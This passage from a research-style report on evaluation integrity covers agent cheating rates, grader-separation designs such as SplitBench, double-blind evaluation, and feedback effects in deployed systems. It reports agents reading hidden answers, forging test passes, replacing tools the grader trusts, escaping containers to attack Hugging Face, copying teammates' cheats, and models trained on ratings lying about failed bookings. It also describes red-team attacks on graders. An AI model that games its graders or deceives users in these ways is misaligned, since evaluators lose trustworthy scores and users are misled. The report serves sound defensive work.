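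The Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Kunvar Thaman published in 2026, reports a higher maximum rate. It tests 13 models on tool-use tasks without internet access, so the models can't look up solutions. According to Kouremetis and colleagues' summary, exploit rates ranged from 0% for the newest Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tightening the environment cut exploits by 87.7%.

Other studies count reading and altering together in one number. AISI counts web searches, attacks on systems that aren't the target and attempts to extract the answer from the evaluation software. The kinds of cheating it found varied widely between models, so we can't isolate tampering by subtracting a fixed share. Zheng and colleagues found that the mix also varies by benchmark. Nearly all the exploits on ClawsBench began with the agent seeing protected data, while those on Terminal-Bench 3 mainly began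 with weak tests or changes to things the grader trusts. The balance between reading and altering seems to depend heavily on which routes a benchmark leaves open.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in ordinary use. A language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering and 87 as metric spoofing, but nobody has verified the complaints. They show that users report tampering outside laboratories, but 45 out of 3,607 is a share of complaints and can't be converted to a rate per run, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

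### Why the rates are so far apart

The share of runs with an exploit depends heavily on how the runs were selected. In the collection that Zheng and colleagues studied, 314 runs (69%) contain an exploit, but that share reflects which runs they chose, including some with elicited exploits. They chose 55 of the 23,648 runs available from SkillsBench, and 48 of those 55 contain exploits. Those 48 are 87% of the chosen runs and 0.2% of the available runs. Neither figure is a base rate, because nobody labelled the runs that weren't chosen.

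Task difficulty also matters. Roth and colleagues ranked tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, and agents opened the planted folder more often on the harder ones. METR's 2025 figures, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, show a wider gap, with cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering, but those two sets differ in more than difficulty.

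At the extreme, ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tests that contradict the written requirements, so they can pass only by cheating. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on it, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. The ranking of models also changed between tests, as GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

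Evaluators sometimes create impossible tasks by accident. When AISI misconfigured one of its security tests, the model tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert. A broken task therefore wastes a run and may also be where cheating is most likely.

**The model** also makes a large difference. AISI used an automated monitor to check 475 runs from each of five models on its security tests for any attempt to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which AISI regards as lower bounds. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal.

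The most recent comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer model can cheat less than its predecessor: Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. The interval around that 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between low rates mean little.

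Gray Swan's test defines cheating unusually broadly, so its 62.8% figure is not a tampering rate. The definition covers tampering with the scorer and crossing any other boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it doesn't involve false evaluation data.

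### Choosing a starting estimate

The evidence supports rough ranges for how often a recent model tampers in a single run when the route is open and reasonably easy to find. Evaluators can replace these with local figures once they have them.

| Situation | Share of runs to assume | Measured rates behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can look up answers and no rule forbids it | 20–50% | 22.7–47.7% with planted answers, 33.0% on Cybench |
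| The prompt warns against shortcuts in general terms | 10–25% | 11.8–25.0% for four models, 59.8% for a fifth |
| The prompt names the forbidden route | 0–20% | 0–16.3% with planted answers, 8.5–18.6% on Cybench |
| The agent can alter files or data used for scoring | 1–15% | 0.2–1.6% in CAISI's logs, 0–13.9% in the Reward Hacking Benchmark |
| The task has no honest solution | Most runs | 78–100% on ImpossibleBench |

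The range for altering data is the least certain, because one piece of evidence comes from older models and the other covers a broader class of exploits. All of the evidence in the table comes from tests on computers. A support agent that can mislabel its own tickets works in a different setting, so its owner should treat the range as a guess until an audit produces a better estimate.

How much the tampering rate matters depends on the decision the score is used for. Let u be the share of runs that use an improper route, and q the share of those runs that pass but would have failed without it. Tampering then raises the score by u × q. In the Dreadnode runs without a rule, u was 33.0% and 47% of the cheating runs passed, so cheating can't have added more than 15.4 points. q was probably much lower than 47%, since many of those models could solve the tasks anyway. If u is 2%, the inflation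 can't exceed 2 points, whatever q is. That hardly matters in a choice between agents that score 60% and 75%, but it could change the choice between agents that score 74% and 75%.

Testing can find a case of tampering even when the rate is low. At 2% per run, 100 independent runs have an 87% chance of including at least one case. A low rate can also produce no cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the planted folder in 88 runs after the explicit ban, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.4%.

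These rates don't reflect severity. A web search for a puzzle's name counts as much as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The calculations also assume that agents work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. If agents can read each other's submissions, an evaluator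 should therefore plan for one agent's cheat to spread to most of them, however rarely agents cheat when working alone.

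## Separating the grader and its data from the agent

Rules in the prompt make cheating rarer, but some models break them. Evaluators therefore also need segregation, which removes ways to cheat by keeping the collection, storage and grading of evaluation data outside the agent's reach. The degree of segregation varies. A designer might only hide the file of expected answers, or might grade the agent's work in a separate environment from the one where the agent runs.

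Coding tests are hard to separate from the agent because, as with the robot program described earlier, the agent's code can interfere with the grading while it is under way. The designer therefore has to keep both the agent and its code away from anything that decides the score.

### From hidden files to an outside verdict

The simplest measure is to hide the grader's files while the agent works. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenAI's o3 that had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps. The agent found a folder of the grader's data beside the task files, copied the finished list and finished in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder from the agent's environment, the same agent solved the task honestly.

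The designer can also make the task files read-only, so that the agent can't rewrite the tests or the inputs. But the agent may still be able to change other files on the machine. Houlamy and colleagues recount a Terminal-Bench exploit in which an agent replaced a download tool. The test setup later used that tool to install the program that runs the tests, and received a modified version that reported success regardless of the agent's work. Read-only task files would not have prevented this, because the download tool wasn't a task file.

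Running the tests in a fresh environment helps. The evaluator starts a clean copy of the original environment and adds only the work the task asks for, which leaves out the replaced tool. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, grades this way, and so does SWE-bench. But the submission still runs in the same environment as the tests. SWE-bench's scoring software reads the results from the test log, and a submission can print lines there that look like passes. The software detects these fake passes only if the test command also ends with an error.

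The designer should keep the expected answers outside the environment that runs a submission, so that the submission can't read them. File permissions protect the answers less well. In October 2026 the developers of Harbor, the software behind both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, added a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted user account, but the answers stay in the same container, where code that gets around the permissions could read them.

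The tests might still report their own results, which the agent could forge. The designer can instead have them return the program's output, such as a number or a line of text, and have a separate program outside the agent's reach compare it with the expected answer, so that a forged message that every test passed has no effect.

Finally, the designer needs a separate rule that errors count as failures, because a grader on another machine can still be fail-open.

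### Following one answer through SplitBench

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, combines all of these measures. Its running example is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent must extend ABS so that programmers can pick out every second or third character of a string, as in Python. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace".

In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the answer "ace", and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench divides that file in two. A trusted program called the Oracle holds the expected values and runs outside the test environment. A small program called the adapter runs each expression inside the test environment and returns the result.

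In a run, the agent edits the source code of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS scripts, and can try it on expressions of its own. When the agent finishes, SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment and compares the files in the source folder with the originals. It copies the changed files into a clean environment and builds the interpreter. The Oracle releases the expression, the adapter runs it, and SplitBench checks that the reply has the permitted format and size. The Oracle then compares the reply with "ace".

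| Crossing | What gets through | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent to SplitBench | Changed files in the source folder | Running processes, replaced tools, edited test files |
| From the Oracle to the test environment | The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` | The expected value "ace" |
| From the test environment to the Oracle | The value that came out | Any claim that the test passed |
| From the Oracle to the agent | Nothing | The verdict, which goes only to the people running the evaluation |

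SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment, including the adapter. Such code could send any reply, but it would still have to produce "ace", a value it was never sent. It also can't pass the expression on, because the environment has no network access and SplitBench destroys it afterwards.

Each group of tests also gets its own copy of the environment. One Terminal-Bench task requires a file that works both as a Python program and as a C program. The original tests run the two versions in the same place, so the Python version can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this by running the two versions in separate environments.

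The reply itself could be an attack on the Oracle. In one early conversion, the Oracle used a number from the reply to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. Every Oracle now has time and memory limits, and the test fails if a reply crashes the Oracle or anything else breaks inside the test environment. Only a fault in the underlying infrastructure makes an attempt invalid, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass.

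The design needs only two secrets, the hidden data and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run. Everything else can be public, including the code that compares the answers. This suits benchmarks whose grading code is already online.

### What conversion costs, and which tasks it leaves out

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and wrote no new ones. For each task, one agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 did the conversion and another tried to find faults in the result. At public prices, this cost a median of about $10 per task and about $3,000 in total, excluding the coordinating agents and later changes to the rules. The string-slicing task needed 560 lines of new code.

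The reviewing agents were necessary. They found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, and at least one security problem in 67 tasks.

Before accepting a conversion, the researchers also ran attacks written for that task, 429 in all. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily work that doesn't solve the task can pass. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is less informative because a conversion had to reject its attacks to be included.

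A converted task's grader should also give honest work the same verdict as the original grader. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempted every task several times, and both graders then judged copies of the same files. They agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original tests crashed but the original grader counted a pass. In another twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added broken ones, which SplitBench ignores. In the last, the submission behaved differently from one run to the next.

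The figure leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting them as disagreements would lower it only slightly, to 98.2%. The agents also passed about as many tasks as before and took about as long.

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, eight failed for practical reasons, such as size or a reference solution that didn't pass its own tests. The design rules out the other 14:

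- Five need special privileges or changes to protected parts of the system.
- Four set a speed target.
- Three ask for a running process, such as a server.
- Two ask for work outside any folder that SplitBench could sensibly collect.

Most of these tasks can't be checked from files and returned values alone. SplitBench copies files, so a server that the agent left running isn't carried over. SplitBench also can't verify speed, because the submission controls the environment it runs in and there is no trusted record of the computation. All 14 come from Terminal-Bench, where 68 of 89 tasks converted, compared with 112 of 113 in DeepSWE. A benchmark of browser or desktop tasks would probably lose more, since the result of many such tasks is the state of a running system.

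Software tasks often come with regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the DeepSWE tasks that did convert, SplitBench accepts the test program's own report of the regression results, which a submission can forge. The tests of the new feature still go through the Oracle, so a forged report alone can't pass the task, but it could hide damage to the rest of the program.

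### What still gets past the Oracle

Agreement on honest work is weak evidence of security, so Houlamy and colleagues also told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass on each converted task without solving it. The model made one attempt per task with only a description of SplitBench, and another with the task's grading code as well. It never had the hidden data. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 307 it completed, 64 passed.

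| Why the attempt passed | Without the grading code | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| All passes | 22 of 139 (16%) | 42 of 168 (25%) |

The 47 passes through weak tests involved 34 tasks, and the original graders accepted 40 of the same submissions. The answers were secret and the verdict was secure, but the tests checked too little. One task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and the attacker submitted a Python program that compiled and ran the old COBOL. Another was to fix a program that crashed, and the attacker made the program exit before it reached the faulty part.

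Another 12 passes relied on answers that the attacker remembered or found online. Both benchmarks are public, so their expected answers are hidden only from the test environment. Keeping "ace" in the Oracle doesn't help if the model learned the test file in training. To prevent this, a benchmark has to keep its test cases unpublished.

The three faked implementations show the limits of checking values. One task was to add rolling-window statistics to a software library, and the submission passed the work to a different library that already had them. Hiding the expected results protects a test only if they are hard to guess, and in another case they were things like an error message, which the attacker could work out from the task and the Oracle's code.

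The two conversion errors were ordinary mistakes. One conversion didn't check the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, an AI agent wrote a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the correct chess move, and another agent approved it. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion unless the benchmark has been through a full round of attacks.

No attempt used a flaw in SplitBench, but the attacker was instructed not to escape its container or attack the network controls or the underlying machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's operating-system kernel, and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident agents used a known kernel vulnerability to escape a container. An exploit like that would defeat every boundary described here. The result therefore supports dividing the grading work, but the strength of the containers remains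 an assumption.

A better sandbox wouldn't replace that division either, because most attacks on ordinary graders use access that the benchmark itself provides, such as permission to submit a file that the test program will load. The researchers also tried their attacker on the original graders. It completed only 96 attempts because the model's safeguards intervened in the rest. In 71 of them, the submission passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions.

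### Which measures close the most routes

A designer who can't adopt the whole scheme needs to know which parts to adopt first. To estimate this, Zheng and colleagues used their annotated exploit episodes from 178 task packages and asked which exploits each isolation measure would have made impossible on its own. They counted a package as closed on one of their seven integrity dimensions only if the measure stopped every recorded exploit that used that dimension.

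| Measure, used alone | Exposed packages it closes |
|---|---|
| Run the tests in a separate environment | 82–95% on four dimensions: hidden observation, trusted state, handoff and source of the reward |
| Run the agent as a user without special privileges | About half on hidden observation and trusted state |
| Hide the grader's files until the tests run | Most of what a separate environment closes on hidden observation |
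| Make task files read-only | A third on trusted state |
| Block network access | 2% |
| Restrict system calls and other low-level privileges | 2% |
| Start each trial in a fresh environment | None |

The separate test environment is clearly the best single measure. The last row covers a different measure, resetting the machine between trials, which doesn't help if the tests then run in the place where the agent has just been working.

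No measure in the table fixed fail-open handling or weak tests, because both concern how the grader interprets what it receives. The designer has to correct them in the grading code and in the tests.

The figure for network access is low because most of the exploits in these benchmarks used material already on the machine. In the Dreadnode study of Cybench, by contrast, nearly all the cheating used web searches, so cutting off web access would have blocked the main method. Designers should give network limits much higher priority when a task's answers are online.

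These are also estimates about past exploits, and agents had no chance to look for another way in. According to Houlamy and colleagues, a team led by Zeng moved the tests for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate, clean container and hardened them over several rounds, but an attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The 82–95% range is probably a fair guide to how well separation works against ordinary runs, but separation can often fail against a determined attacker when the verdict still comes from the place where the agent's code runs.

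#### Two experiments that switched defences on and off

Atinafu and Cohen compared two defences against cheating by agents that had to improve a machine-learning model. The agents could cheat by changing the code that computes the score or by reading the test data during training. The researchers ran scripted attacks with no defence, with each defence alone, and with both.

Scoring with a clean outside copy of the code stopped every attempt to change the score, but every attempt to read the test data still succeeded. Denying access to the test data stopped the attempts to read it but not the attempts to change the score. With both defences in place, none of the 120 attacks per model worked. A benchmark therefore needs both, because locking the grader does not hide the answers, and hiding the answers does not protect the grader.

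When the same models worked without an attack script, they tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. That rate probably doesn't generalize, because the study used two small open models and three tasks. The runs were also split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may account for most of the attempts.

Outside scoring also made the median run about 25–31% longer, but the full set of defences added only about 2% to control runs, where the agent changed nothing. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra evaluations that active agents trigger.

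Thaman tested four measures on 13 models, using multi-step tasks such as log analysis and data processing. In the baseline, the grading scripts and related data were in the agent's workspace, as is common practice.

| Condition | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 6.5% |
| Random file names or one-off codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Recomputing intermediate steps | 4.4% |
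| Removing the grader's data from the workspace | 4.1% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, with strict formats and errors counted as failures | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The measures work better together than their individual results would predict. If each had cut the rate by its own percentage independently, 1.3% would have remained. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protection didn't hinder honest work. Each attempt cost between $5 and $50 to run, which makes repeated trials expensive and leaves small differences between models uncertain.

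All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find subtler exploits. A clean record is also a poor reason to skip separation, because a model that never cheats on standard tasks may still cheat on harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on harder versions with the same shortcuts available. An increase that small could be chance for a single model, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9% to 22.3%.

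### A current benchmark and a training run

Some evaluators accept less separation because their grader needs to see more. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that test engineering judgement as well as working code. The grader is a language model that reads the agent's transcript, runs its program and sometimes opens the application in a browser. It does this in the agent's own container, an arrangement that SplitBench avoids.

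Several safeguards compensate. The software copies in the grading criteria only after the agent has finished, and stops any processes the agent left running. The agent and the grader have network access only to the services that run their models. The grader receives the test results as evidence, along with a list of the agent's changes, so it can check whether the agent rewrote the tests. The software takes the grade from the grader's output rather than from a file the agent could edit. It also records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages.

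These precautions are sensible, but their designers have to anticipate each kind of interference, whereas keeping the answers outside protects against kinds that nobody has thought of. Heiner and colleagues describe no attack campaign against the precautions, so it is hard to say how much interference they prevent.

The benchmark's treatment of errors is more questionable. If an attempt runs past the five-hour limit or ends in an agent error, the benchmark discards it and runs it again. If no repeat produces a valid grade, the attempt is left out of the pass rate. A model that tends to crash or run out of time on tasks it would have failed therefore gets extra tries, and its score rises in the same way as the support agent's did when it marked failures as duplicates. The rule is fair to a model that suffers a network fault, and nothing suggests that any model exploited it. SplitBench's rule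 is safer because it excuses only faults that the agent's code couldn't have caused.

Developers face the same problem in training, where the grader's verdict becomes the reward. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If 0.1% of them had earned a reward by cheating, cheating would have been rewarded more than 100,000 times.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection graded software submissions in a separate environment and removed later versions of the code from the project history so that the agent couldn't look up the solution. A language model then examined the submissions that passed, and those it judged to be cheats received no reward. For command-line tasks, the reference solution had to pass all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to fail all five. An adversarial agent with a catalogue of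 known tricks also attacked the tasks, and Reflection dropped every task it beat.

Dropping the tasks that are easiest to cheat on is convenient in training, where one task can usually replace another. It is less suitable for a benchmark, because those tasks may also test something the rest don't, such as running a live service, and removing them changes what the score means.

### When two organisations don't trust each other

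The setups described so far assume that one evaluator controls both the agent's environment and the grader. Outside evaluations are harder because one organisation owns the model and another owns the test. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, the developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it risks losing its most valuable property. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on promises not to log the questions.

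In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to avoid this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluator can't access the model's weights and Google can't access the evaluator's questions. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions included private material from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also contributed unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

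The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilot, describes an enclave running on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. PySyft, privacy software from the non-profit OpenMined, controlled what each side could learn. Cryptographic checks then gave both sides evidence that their material had stayed private, which a contract can't provide.

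Keeping the test secret from developers protects against more than inflated scores. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security hardware for AI chips, points out that a developer who knows the test could also train a model to hide an ability on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. A government testing for dangerous cyber skills would worry about this at least as much as about an inflated score.

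The privacy evidence doesn't by itself show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The hardware proposal treats this as a separate guarantee that would let the evaluator verify which model was tested without learning its details. Without such a check, a developer could submit a more cautious version for testing and sell another, even if both sides' secrets stayed safe.

The enclave also can't make a score trustworthy if the questions have already reached a developer through a previous test or a careless contractor. Nor does it ensure that the questions are good or the grading is correct. The 47 passes in SplitBench showed that hiding a weak test doesn't make it stronger.

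Both sides still have to trust the enclave. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluator depended on the hardware and the cryptographic checks to keep Google out. An evaluator with more at stake might prefer a machine that neither party owns.

The pilot's test was also fairly easy to protect, because a model that answers written questions has few ways to reach the grader. An agent that runs code inside the enclave could read the answers or forge the result, even if the enclave kept the questions secret from the developer. A double-blind test of agents would therefore need a division like SplitBench's inside the enclave, with the Oracle and its hidden data in a part that the agent's code can't reach.

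## Collecting separate evaluation data when a deployed system affects what is measured

A sealed grader works well for a fixed test, where the cases and the right answers exist before the system sees anything. Once a system is in use, its evaluation data come from the people and processes it deals with. For instance, an AI support agent writes to the customer whose reply will be used to score it. The agent can influence that reply without access to the grader, so the evaluator needs some data that the system did not influence.

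The system may change which cases get a label, the outcome itself, or how people rate it. In the notation of the first section, missing labels affect T_kept − T, and swayed ratings affect R − T_kept. Changing the outcome alters T, so accurate records can still misrepresent how good the system's predictions were.

This influence need not be deliberate. A hospital alert that tells doctors a blood test is unnecessary has no aims, yet it can stop them from ordering most of the tests needed to check it. People often buy a system for this influence.

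### When an alert removes the results needed to score it

Doctors order many blood tests whose results a model could have predicted. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied models that predict whether a test will come back abnormal. When the model predicts either result with near certainty, the software suggests skipping the test. If the doctor skips it, there is no result to compare with the prediction. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen call this label selection, meaning that only some of the cases the system handled have a known outcome.

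The missing cases are mostly easy ones, because the alert appears only when the model's confidence is high. The remaining results come disproportionately from patients for whom its confidence was low. The score would therefore fall after launch, and a team watching it might switch off a model that works.

One possible correction is to estimate how often doctors follow the alert and give the remaining cases more weight to match. Corbin and colleagues advise against this because doctors probably override alerts partly for reasons that aren't in the patient's record. Patients whose doctors insist on a test would then differ from those whose doctors skip it in ways the evaluator can't see.

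Their solution is to let a random number decide. When the model is confident enough to trigger an alert, the software withholds it with a fixed probability p, and the doctor orders the test as usual. The evaluator uses those results and ignores the ones from doctors who overrode an alert. Each result then counts 1/p times, to stand in for the similar cases that have no result. This is inverse-probability weighting. If mᵢ is 1 when the model was right about case i and 0 when it was wrong, and pᵢ is the probability that case i gets a label, the estimated accuracy is

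Σ(mᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

where both sums run over the labelled cases only. An order that triggers no alert always produces a result, so its weight is 1.

Suppose doctors start 10,000 orders, and the software withholds 5% of its alerts.

| | Orders | Model right | Usable results | Model right among these | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 285 | 20 |
| Model unsure | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1 |

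The model's true accuracy is 8,100 out of 10,000, or 81%. The unweighted usable results give 2,685 out of 4,300, or 62%. Weighting them gives (285 × 20 + 2,400) / (300 × 20 + 4,000), which equals the true accuracy of 81%.

Real samples won't match so neatly, and a smaller p makes the estimate noisier. One unlucky result among the withheld alerts moves the score by 0.2 points when p is 5%, but by 1 point when p is 1%, because each of those results then counts 100 times. But a larger p means more unnecessary blood tests.

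Corbin and colleagues tried this on Stanford hospital records, with separate models for hematocrit, troponin I and sodium tests. They simulated the alerts on 10,000 orders per test and deleted every result that an alert would have prevented. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen abnormal result than to a randomly chosen normal one. The unweighted estimates were up to 20% too low. The weighted estimates recovered the true value at every setting, but they varied more when p was small.

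Missing labels can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation with artificial data, the true AUROC was 0.84, but it appeared to be 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 0.91 when easy cases were. When the outcome itself determined which cases had labels, AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the share of positive predictions that were correct appeared to be 61% or 86% instead of 75%. One metric can therefore stay the same even when the labels aren't representative. Weighting corrected all of these errors, but the researchers knew the exact probability that each case would have a label because they had set it. The owner of a real system can know these probabilities too by using random withholding.

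Corbin and others have since tested such an alert on real patients. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions at two hospitals. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients averaged 1.54 blood-count results, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, and the secondary safety outcomes were no worse. The alert therefore removed only about 15% of the labels. The earlier simulations deleted every result after an alert, so their 20% error is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

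### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the event it predicts, which researchers call performativity. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write the probability of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x describes the case and ŷ is the prediction. Performativity occurs when this probability changes with the prediction. In one of their examples, a lender who expects a business to fail may refuse it a loan, and the refusal can push the business into bankruptcy. The prediction then looks accurate partly because the lender acted on it.

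In hospitals, by contrast, acting on a model's warnings often makes them look less accurate than they were. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to return within 30 days, and 40% of them would do so with ordinary care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 800 of them, who are otherwise similar to the other 200, and this halves their risk. Then 160 of the 800 return, along with 80 of the other 200. The records show that 24% of the flagged patients returned, compared with the 40% who would have returned with ordinary care.

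In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) analyzed this kind of readmission model in detail. Their model predicts each patient's risk twice, with and without a follow-up appointment. This avoids the mistake in the example, but a bias remains. If doctors trust the model, the patients they leave without follow-up are mainly at low risk. Checking only the prediction that matches the care each patient received then makes predictions of high risk look less reliable than they are, and predictions of low risk look more reliable.

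The paper compares three things a hospital could monitor, each with two sources of data. One source is ordinary records, where doctors decide who gets a follow-up appointment. The other is a randomised study, which assigns these appointments with probabilities that the evaluator knows.

| What the hospital monitors | With ordinary records | With randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| How often warnings and reassurances are correct on average | Needs complete records, some variation in treatment and a preliminary study of how doctors decide | Needs only that every patient could get either option |
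| The same, within chosen groups of patients | As above, plus a threshold for each group | As above, plus a threshold for each group |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Needs complete records | Needs neither assumption |

"Complete records" means the data include everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. "Some variation in treatment" means every kind of patient has some chance of either option. The hospital can't verify these assumptions from its records. The second assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors who trust it will treat nearly all high-risk patients the same way.

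Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden drop in the model's performance under twelve sets of conditions. Each monitor kept a running total of the model's shortfalls and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. A monitor that did not correct for the feedback was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Among the corrected monitors, the check for risks that were too extreme was consistently the most likely to detect the drop. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because they may come from one small group or from a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

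Randomising sped up detection when the model got worse for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the model got worse for patients without follow-up. In ordinary records, more patients went without follow-up, so there was more information about them. For this hospital, the paper suggests checking for extreme risks with ordinary records, which requires no randomisation. That seems reasonable if the records are complete, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when they aren't, and incomplete records are the main reason to randomise.

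An owner also has to decide what to randomise. Feng and colleagues randomise the treatment to find out whether the predictions are accurate. Withholding the prediction for randomly chosen patients instead tests whether patients do better when their doctors have it, and a model could pass either test and fail the other.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that an owner can run while collecting data, before training a model. It assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are a and b, the approximate minimum number of cases per group at the usual 5% significance level is

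N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 20% requires about 144 cases per group, while distinguishing 30% from 28% requires nearly 4,000. With these minimum sample sizes, the test would detect a real effect of that size only about half the time, so a careful study needs roughly twice as many cases. The formula also assumes that predictions affect all cases alike. If they helped some people and harmed others, the effects could cancel out. Finally, someone has to act on the random predictions, which is easy to accept for advertisements but very hard to defend for palliative care.

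### When the system changes how people rate it

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and developers use them for training as well as evaluation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the failure. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

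The models also learned which users to mislead. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The trained model gave it to those users and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This sometimes helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced the lie with subtler attempts to steer users away from booking. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. The experiments involved no real users, the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and the models are small by current standards. The results show that training on ratings can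 produce this behaviour but give little evidence of how often it does.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence from a study in which 200 people shopped for products with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied both sets of training ratings.

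| Training | Immediate rating, out of 5 | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
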